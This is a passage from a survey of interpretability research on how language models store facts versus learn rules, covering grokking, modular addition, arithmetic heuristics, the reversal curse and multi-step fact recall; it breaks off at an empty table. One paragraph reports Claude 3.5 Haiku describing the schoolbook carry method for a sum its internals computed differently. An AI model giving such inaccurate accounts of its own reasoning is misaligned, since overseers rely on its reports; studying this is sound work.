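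In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed an entire small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wanted to exclude explanations that merely list a model's behaviour. For example, one could invent a separate set of weights for every training text, each giving the right output for that text alone. Together, these sets would reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly, but they would be a lookup table of the training data and would not explain how the model works.

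To prevent this, they require that the pieces an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination, fully or partly. During training, a search program looks for the combinations that do the most damage. The invented sets of weights fail this test because they interfere with each other when several are present. If a network stores a fact in weights that other inputs don't use, a piece for that fact could still pass. It is less clear what happens when thousands of facts share the same neurons.

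The decomposition doesn't yet fully meet this standard. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the model's output probabilities had shifted by 0.83 in KL divergence, a standard measure of difference, and after 320 steps they had shifted by 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues also haven't explained how the pieces interact inside the MLP neurons, where a lookup would join the parts of a name. Their detailed examples concern pronouns, closing brackets and emoticons rather than facts. They nevertheless describe the approach as more or less ready to use on larger models in a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

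In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) apply a related method to single matrices in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They link each piece of a matrix to one feature in the model's activations and train the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output directly. To test whether the pieces had clear meanings, they gave a language model four text examples that activated one piece and one that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time for a matrix in Gemma 2 2B. With pieces from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it did no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

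This improvement in scale comes with weaker evidence about memorisation. Cao and colleagues dropped the training objective that tests whether pieces can be removed independently, because it had mixed or negative effects on their results. Bushnaq and colleagues rely on that test to exclude invented lookup tables. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special case of their method, so a piece that seems to store a fact could be an artefact of the decomposition, as in Olah's example.

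## How a learned rule differs from a table inside the network

No rule determines which sport an athlete plays, which is one reason the lookup in Pythia was so hard to explain. Addition modulo 113, by contrast, follows a rule that researchers have read from the weights of a small transformer. Early in training, the same network answers from something like a table of its training examples, so the table and the rule can be compared in one network.

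### Generalising long after memorising

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its digits or order. In one run, they trained the network on half of the division problems, and it got nearly all of these right in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and came close to perfect only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation grokking.

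The delay grew quickly as the training data shrank. For one operation, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the problems, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the typical delay by 40% to 50%. Weight decay, a training penalty that keeps pulling every weight towards zero, helped most. It more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most of the other changes the team tried.

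Some networks only memorised their training problems and did not find the rule. This happened with x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when the network trained on 95% of the problems. The formula takes about 20 characters of Python, so a network can fail to find even a very short description of a table, at least within the 100,000 steps that Power and colleagues allowed.

A network can learn a rule without the long delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks like these. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained more than a thousand small networks and found that grokking occurs only when the network size, amount of data and weight decay are all in the right range. With stronger weight decay, for example, a network can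 go straight to the general solution. Grokking is useful to researchers mainly because memorising and generalising happen at different times.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The network places the numbers around a circle, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, it takes three steps:

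1. The embedding turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

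A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. The highest score therefore goes to the c that equals the remainder when a + b is divided by 113.

A 12-hour clock, which adds modulo 12, is a smaller example. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and −0.5 for 7. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 120°, which is 4 o'clock, the correct answer to 9 + 7 on a clock.

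With one frequency, the neighbouring answers 3 and 5 score 0.87, not far below the right answer's 1. A second frequency, which moves 150 degrees per hour instead of 30, separates them:

| Answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and each of its neighbours would score about −2.

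Step 2 requires multiplication, which a neuron does not do directly. But a neuron that adds two numbers and squares the result produces (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y², which contains the product xy. Pearce and colleagues proved that, for any modulus they considered and with inputs already placed on a circle, five neurons that square their inputs can add exactly. This works because the unwanted terms cancel when the neurons are evenly spaced. The usual function σ bends in a roughly similar way, so ordinary neurons can approximate this.

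Several experiments confirm that the network works this way. Nanda and colleagues removed every component of the output except those at the five frequencies, and the network's loss, the measure of error used in training, fell by 70%. Removing any one of the five raised the loss substantially. When they deleted ten directions in the MLP layer's output, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that different training settings can lead a network to a different mechanism for the same task.

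Even this rule contains a small table. The embedding has a row for each of the 113 numbers, and each row needs ten values to give the number's position on five circles. That makes 1,130 values, compared with 12,769 entries in the full addition table. With the full table, someone could also change the answer to 50 + 60 without changing any other answer, whereas moving 50 to another position on the network's circles would change the angles for all 225 sums that include it.

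### Measuring the two parts during training

Since the rule uses only five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of the network's performance came from it at each point in training. They used two quantities:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the rule gets better.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those five frequencies are missing. It stays low as long as the network can answer from memory, because a memorised table is spread over all frequencies and loses little when five are removed.

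They also tracked the sum of the squared weights. Together these divide the training into three phases, measured in epochs, or passes through the training examples:

| | Memorisation, epochs 0–1,400 | Circuit formation, 1,400–9,400 | Cleanup, 9,400–14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on training sums | falls | stays low | stays low |
| Loss on unseen sums | high | high | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
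| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Sum of squared weights | – | falls | falls sharply |

In the middle phase, the network's answers hardly change, but it comes to depend less on the table and more on the rule. Its answers to unseen sums suddenly improve only in the last phase, when weight decay removes what is left of the table. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other operations, attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which overwhelms the general solution until the table is removed.

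Pearce and colleagues showed the same process in a simpler task. They trained a network to classify sequences of thirty 1s and 0s by whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. While it was memorising its 1,200 training sequences, it had large weights on all thirty digits. Most of the weights then changed smoothly, and accuracy on new sequences jumped when the last weights on the 27 irrelevant digits shrank away.

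Only someone who already knows the rule can use these measures. Calculating restricted loss requires knowing the five frequencies the finished network uses, and another training run may produce different ones. Nobody could calculate it for a skill in a language model without first finding the algorithm.

### Why the rule replaces the table

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, the fall in the weights suggests that weight decay favours the rule. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned this into a theory that makes predictions. Training minimises

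loss = prediction error + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the weight decay. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still reduce its prediction error by raising the scores of the right answers, but this takes larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a mechanism efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. When a network contains both a table and a rule, training strengthens whichever is more efficient at the expense of the other.

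Every new example adds an entry to the table, so the table needs more weight to give the same scores. The rule already gives the right answer to the new example, so it doesn't need to change. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule takes 100 units of squared weight and a table takes 0.1 units per example. Training favors the table at 500 examples, when it needs 50 units, but favors the rule at 3,830 examples, when the table needs 383. The two need the same amount at 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size.

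To check this, they needed networks with only one of the two mechanisms. For the table, they trained networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. For the rule, they trained networks on large data sets and kept those in which over 95% of the output came from the trigonometric components. The table needed larger weights as the number of examples grew, but the rule did not. The results varied a good deal between training runs, and the most efficient tables needed smaller weights than the rule.

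The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums modulo 113 until they made no errors, then continued training them on only a small part of the data. If that part had fewer than a certain number of examples, accuracy on the sums left out fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero, an effect they named "ungrokking". As the theory predicts, this threshold did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, α, which multiplies the penalty on both mechanisms equally.

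Near the critical training-set size, the two mechanisms should be evenly matched. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of that size. At least six networks ended with a mixture of the two mechanisms that got only some of the unseen sums right, including one with 83% accuracy. This is weaker support for the theory than the collapse, because the outcome was rare and was possible under the theory but not required by it.

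The theory is incomplete, because the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also favours efficient solutions, though less strongly than weight decay does. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes removing the network's means of memorising by building in constraints, for example so that the order of the two numbers cannot matter. The network is then expected to skip the memorising phase.

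No rule can replace the table for facts such as the capitals of countries, however many of these facts the model learns. Arithmetic in a language model is a harder case. The theory of Varma and colleagues assumes an efficient rule that is learned slowly and an inefficient table that is learned quickly, with nothing in between, but they expect realistic training to produce many mechanisms of intermediate speed and efficiency.

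### A small table inside a general method

Lindsey and colleagues, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95 when it answers immediately, without writing out any steps. They found two calculations that run in parallel:

- One works with approximate sizes. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other works with last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

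Neither the estimate of 92 nor the last digit of 5 gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The last-digit features work as a lookup table with 100 possible entries, one for each pair of digits, whereas a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000. Like Chatterjee's network of tables, the combination can answer questions that aren't listed in any of its parts.

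The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps to predict the year of publication, because 36 years after 1959 is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The rest of the model used the new digit as it had used the old one, so the later steps do not depend on a particular pair of digits. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of 38 or 39 minutes that starts at minute 6 should end at minute 45.

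When a user asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. No such step appeared in the analysis. The model learned to explain addition from texts that explain it, and it learned to add separately.

The analysis used cross-layer transcoders, which can make a multi-step calculation look like a single lookup. The citation experiment shows that the digit feature affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the original network finds the last digit in one step.

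### Many narrow heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined single neurons in four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers from the middle of the network upwards then produce the answer. In each of these layers, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer) were enough to account for most of the layer's effect on the answer.

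Most of the important neurons follow a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to the remainder when a number is divided, for example when the first number is even, or to a pattern of digits. Nikankin and colleagues called each pattern a heuristic and sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of heuristic.

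In a made-up example, four heuristics together single out 158, the answer to 226 − 68. One neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 140 to 160, a third to every even number and a fourth to every number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158 gets all four points. Several others, including 148 and 168, get three, so if one neuron fails to activate, 158 may lose its lead.

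Switching off all the neurons for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems to which that heuristic applies by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. When the model got a problem wrong, the relevant neurons added less in total to the score of the right answer than when it got one right. A lack of heuristics did not cause these mistakes, since the problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right.

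Pythia-6.9B, whose intermediate versions are public, relied on heuristics from the earliest version that could do arithmetic well, and it gradually added more. Nothing like grokking appeared during its training. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised list of answers. They note that people defined the types of heuristic, and that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

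### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more orderly representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They described the vector for a number a with nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a generalised helix, because a point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle with period 2 separates odd from even.

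To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers changed the first number in a prompt, inserted either the original number's vector or an approximation of it, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. The full vector raised the score by 8.34, and the nearest point on the helix raised it by 7.21. An approximation using the nine directions that best summarise the vectors raised it by 6.13, and a curve with no periodic part raised it by only 3.09. The helix did less well on other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it probably isn't everything a model encodes about a number.

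Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as the small transformer does. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b, and later layers extract the answer from it. At some layers, the nine quantities for a + b described the vector at the last position better than a general 27-dimensional summary did.

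### Whether the accounts conflict

Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models cannot explain their different conclusions. Their findings are mostly compatible. The helix describes how the model represents numbers, and the heuristics describe what its neurons do with them. A neuron that detects even numbers can use the helix's circle with period 2, and one that detects a range can use its line. The two calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku are divided in the same way, with one for approximate size and the other for the last digit. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features, but consider them only part of the mechanism.

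The remaining disagreement is about how the model gets from a and b to a + b. It may use rotation, multiplying sines and cosines as the small transformer does, or heuristics, detecting many overlapping patterns and adding up their contributions to the answer. Finding the sum on a helix does not decide between these, since a table of last digits could also produce the position of 5 on the circle with period 10. The models' accuracy gives some support to heuristics, because exact rotation would never fail, while GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right and Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%. But Llama 3.1 8B got 98%, and a noisy rotation would also make mistakes.

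If a model has learned a procedure for arithmetic, whichever account is right should also hold when the calculation isn't written as a bare sum. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer. The rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Switching off the shared neurons quickly destroyed the models' performance in all three formats, while switching off as many random neurons hardly affected it.

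The models often solved a problem in one format and failed in another. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 97% of a set of multiplications written as code, 75% of the same set in symbols and 65% as word problems. Naganna and colleagues copied the activations of the shared neurons from a successful run into a failed run on the same numbers. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

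This is good evidence that the last stage of arithmetic is shared between formats, but weaker evidence about how that stage calculates. The copied activations came from layer 16 onwards, and a simple classifier could read the answer from layer 19, so some of them may have carried the finished answer. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, although the types overlapped substantially. The study also classified neurons by the scheme of Nikankin and colleagues, so it did not test the heuristics against rotation.

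By the definition of generalisation, these models have learned more than a table, but it is hard to say how much more. All 10,000 sums of numbers below 100 may well occur in the training text, and any of these models could store them, since they amount to only about 76,000 bits. For small sums, the evidence against a plain table comes from inside the network, where each neuron responds to many sums at once. There is also no clear boundary between a mechanism made of many narrow parts and stored content. This matters for methods that remove memorised text from the weights, because they can damage arithmetic as well.

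### Memorised exceptions to a rule

A network can also learn a rule and then memorise answers that break it. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, and gave 2,000 of them (5%) random answers with every digit wrong. The network learned to reproduce these wrong answers and still added correctly on new problems.

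Here the network learned the rule first. Within 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct sums even for problems whose training answers were wrong. It began to memorise the wrong answers only after about 5,000 steps. This order is the reverse of grokking, and Du and colleagues do not claim that it always holds.

After memorising wrong answers, the network still computed the correct answer along the way. The researchers applied the final matrix to the output of earlier layers to see which first digit the network favoured. One layer before the end, it favoured the correct digit for about 50% of the memorised problems and the memorised digit for about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were close to 0% and 100%. The network applied the rule first and overrode the result in the last layer, rather than checking a list of exceptions beforehand.

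Before the network memorised any answers, one of its neurons was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation was 2.07 for 3536 + 4028, which is 7,564. The training data wrongly gave the answer as 6,108. After memorisation, the neuron's activation on this problem fell to 0.18, but its overall pattern of activation stayed the same. Du and colleagues call such a change an outlier heuristic. When they restored the activations from before memorisation, the network lost most of its memorised answers but kept its ability to add.

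They found a similar dependence in questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" The training data gave wrong final answers to some of these questions. Erasing the mentor from the network's internal vectors made the network worse at giving these memorised answers, even though it could have learned them without working out who the mentor was.

Du and colleagues conclude that the network does not store these answers in a lookup table, because switching off important attention heads usually weakened memorised answers less than correct ones. This rules out a table that fails completely whenever part of its key is missing, but not a key-value memory with overlapping keys, which can still return the right entry on a partial match. The stronger result is that the exceptions use the same neurons as the rule, so removing them to erase the exceptions would also damage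 the rule.

### Extracting a rule as code

The clearest proof that a network has learned a rule would be a short program that does the same thing. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a method called MIPS that extracts such programs automatically. It works on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a list one item at a time and keeps a vector, the hidden state, as its memory. The method has four steps:

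1. Train networks of different sizes on the task and keep the smallest one that makes no mistakes on test data.
2. Simplify its weights without changing its outputs, for example by rounding any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers. The network's behaviour is now a lookup table that gives the next state and the output for each state and input.
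4. Search for the shortest formula that reproduces the table, and write it as Python.

In a network that adds two binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four tight clusters. Each cluster corresponds to one combination of two bits, the digit to output and the digit to carry. The table for the output digit has eight rows, one for each combination of the carried digit and the two new digits. A formula such as `(carry + x + y) % 2` replaces all eight rows.

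MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks on lists of numbers. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 by writing programs from examples, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison is less informative because Michaud and colleagues left out every task that their recurrent networks could not learn perfectly. Also, a program that a language model writes from examples does not show how another network does the task.

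The method depends on hidden states that form clean clusters or a regular grid. It also tries every way of assigning bits to clusters, which means 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. Its search for formulas covers linear functions and short combinations of ten operations. A language model that adds with hundreds of overlapping, slightly unreliable heuristics in each layer has no such clusters, and an accurate program for it would have to include the heuristics' errors.

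For functions of bits, one of MIPS's candidate formulas lists every combination of inputs that gives an output of 1, so MIPS can return a program even for a table of random bits.

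## Combining, reversing and rephrasing stored facts

An ordinary database stores each fact once, and any program that can read the file can use it. A program can look up Tom Cruise's mother, search the same rows for the person whose mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, or combine two rows to find where Cruise's mother was born. Language models can often do only the first of these, even with facts they can recite perfectly.

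### Asking for a fact in reverse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model further) on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. In one group of 30 facts the name always came first, and in another the description did. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. The researchers then asked questions in both directions:

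| Order in training | Right answers, same order | Right answers, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When questions were reversed, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name. Changing the model size, adding more data and including extra facts in both orders made no difference. Models can reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so the failure is specific to facts stored in the weights.

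A key-value memory works in only one direction. Suppose a linear memory stores the fact as W = v kᵀ, where k stands for Barrington and v for the description. Multiplying W by k returns v, but multiplying W by v returns (k · v) v, which is close to zero because the two vectors are nearly at right angles. The reversed question needs a different matrix, k vᵀ, and training on the forward sentence doesn't require the model to learn it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work that also attributes the problem to an asymmetry in the weights. Storing facts in embeddings doesn't remove the problem. In the selector that Ravfogel and colleagues constructed, France's embedding contains the code for Paris, but Paris's embedding need not contain anything about France.

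Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. The likely reason is that texts about celebrities mention their parents more often than texts about the parents mention their famous children, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the training data.

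*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reversing a fact by exchanging its two names doesn't always produce a valid question. Angela Merkel's mother tongue is German, but "Whose mother tongue is German?" has tens of millions of right answers.

### Training in both directions

Whether a model fails to reverse facts depends on how it learns. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on both the original text and reversed copies that kept names intact, which greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions. The Identity Bridge study reports a fix that requires only additions to the training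 data.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) asked whether such training leads a model to store one fact it can use in both directions or a separate entry for the reverse. They compared two methods. In the first, a model sees a sentence with some words hidden and predicts them from the words on both sides. In the second, an ordinary next-token model reads a sentence with some words hidden and then learns to predict the full sentence. During training, the models saw the test facts only in the forward order.

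| Test facts | Filling in blanks | Next-token training with a masked copy | Either method, if the first name is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows what the training has to include. A model could name the director of a film only if training had made it predict the director from the film. Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared activations in the MLP layers. The activations for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart. Given the change in activations from one fact to another, a linear classifier could not reliably tell whether the second was the reverse of the first. The classifier would miss a non-linear link, but the results fit better with the model storing a fact and its reverse as two separate entries than as one shared fact.

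The gap persists in recent models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. All but one recalled stored facts less often when the question was reversed. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones about facts it had stored. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. The team concludes that the models have learned the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

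The multiple-choice result has another explanation. Suppose the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is among the options. The model can start from Oasis and look up the venue in the forward direction, so one-way storage is enough. Reasoning before answering could help in a similar way, since the model can write down candidates and check each one. With reasoning, GPT-5's gap fell from 9 percentage points to 2.

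### Chaining two facts

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. The intermediate answer, Lennon, is called the bridge entity. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for both names inside six models. They copied a vector from the question into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what the vector represents. They left out questions a model could answer by a shortcut, such as saying "Yoko Ono" when asked for the spouse of Imagine.

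The researchers could read the bridge entity at the last token of "Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases. The final answer appeared later, at the end of the prompt. The table gives the average layer where each first became readable in four of the models:

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, model right | Bridge entity, model wrong | Final answer, model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
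| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

The wrong answers all came from questions where the model could recall each fact separately. Biran and colleagues suggest that Lennon sometimes appears too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact about his spouse. To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that it went through the layers in between a second time. For up to 66% of the failed questions, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This is an upper limit, because they chose the best pair of layers for each question. Lateness also can't explain every failure, since in two of the six models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the model was wrong.

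In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch to see whether it could learn a general rule for chaining facts. The training data contained 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities. For 95% of these facts, it also contained some of the two-step combinations, about seven for each fact. After about 14,000 training steps, the network fitted its training data but got at most 9.2% of unseen combinations right. It came close to 100% after about 50 times as much training, another case of grokking.

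The finished network looked up the bridge entity in its lower layers and the second fact in its upper layers, so it had to store a second copy of each fact used as a second step. This still takes less room than memorising every training example. On these figures, memorising would require storing about 314,000 items, while the two-copy solution needs at most 80,000. The speed of learning depended on the number of combinations per fact and not on the total amount of data, because adding entities increases the number of facts and the number of combinations by the same factor.

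This solution failed for the remaining 5% of facts, which the network had memorised individually but never seen in a combination. It chained none of them correctly, even after 2 million training steps. Nothing in training had required a copy of these facts in the upper layers, so the rule had nothing there to apply to. The same kind of network could, however, compare two entities using facts it had never seen in comparisons, because the two lookups in a comparison don't depend on each other and can use the same layers.

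### The price of answering in one pass

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how the cost grows for a chain of k steps, with N subjects and R relations. They give two constructions that answer without writing anything down, each with k layers:

- **A full table in every layer.** Each MLP has about N × R neurons. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, this is about 65,000 neurons per layer.
- **All answers in the embedding.** Each subject's embedding contains every answer that k steps can reach, and each layer discards the branches that the question rules out. With 16 relations, there are 256 such answers for two steps and 65,536 for four. If each answer takes 72 numbers, as in their single-step construction, four steps need about 4.7 million dimensions. GPT-3 has 12,288.

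A counting argument shows that much of this cost is unavoidable. Different sets of facts require different answers, so the network needs enough bits to tell the sets apart. If D is the number of bits in one embedding and W the number in the attention and MLP weights, then

W ≥ (R − 1) N log₂(N/e) − (N + R) D

With small embeddings, the weights must therefore hold nearly the whole table. Once an embedding has room for a subject's own facts, a limit involving Rᵏ replaces this one. The second limit applies only when there are at least 2R²ᵏ subjects, which is 131,072 for two steps and 16 relations. For embeddings of intermediate size, the proven minimum is also lower than expected, and Ravfogel and colleagues leave that gap open.

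A model that writes out intermediate steps can use the same stored facts at each step, so it doesn't need a second copy. If it writes "John Lennon" before continuing, the next pass starts from Lennon's own embedding, which contains his facts, so each step requires looking up only one fact. One layer is then enough for any number of steps, with an embedding of about R log N + k dimensions.

In experiments with 2,048 subjects, one-layer networks that wrote out the steps were almost perfect even with four steps and 16 relations. Without written steps, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps or relations grew. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks that answered directly, since they had only one layer in the experiment rather than the k layers assumed in the theory. Networks with frozen random embeddings failed in nearly every case even with written steps, because the embedding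 they returned to contained no facts.

### How reasoning helps with a single fact

Reasoning also helps models answer questions about a single fact, even though these have no intermediate steps to write down. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models that can answer with or without reasoning. They drew up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this figure for every model and sometimes nearly doubled it. Questions labelled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones, so the improvement probably did not come mainly from breaking questions into parts.

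Part of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with filler, the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with filler on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Real reasoning gave 27.9% and 56.9%. Filler accounts for most of the gain in a single attempt, but over many attempts it never matched real reasoning. On the first set, more than about 2,000 tokens of filler made the results worse. The chaining theorem does not explain the benefit of filler, since filler contains no intermediate answers.

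The content of the reasoning also matters. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name if it answered directly, but if it reasoned first, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from that list, removed the one that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model again answered correctly, but filler of the same length did not help. Related facts seem to make the right one easier to retrieve.

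Invented facts have the opposite effect. When every fact in the reasoning was correct, 41.4% of final answers on the first set were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models don't, by default, reason in the way that best helps recall, and that reinforcement learning can improve this.

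### Facts learned from too few contexts

In an earlier part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies. They found that a model can store a fact it has seen in only one wording and still be unable to answer a question about it. Training on more varied wordings made the facts easier to recall.

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, reproduced the benefit of variety in a four-layer transformer with 100 facts and ten kinds of surrounding text. The network always learned to recall a fact in contexts it had seen with that fact. If it had seen the fact in too few contexts, it could fail to recall it in new ones however long training continued, depending on how the contexts differed. More contexts slowed learning at first but improved the final results. The researchers then reused the input and output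 vectors of a network trained on varied contexts. With these vectors, the rest of the network could learn to generalise from the narrow data, which shows that a good solution was possible with that data but hard for training to find.

Rewording alone may not be enough. Zhang, Li and Wu, in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 20 pairs of invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion. One version of the text stated each fact in ten wordings. The other only implied it. A passage might give three cities a colour each, and then give the colour of Andoria's capital. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

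| Training text | Direct questions | Multiple choice | Reversed | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
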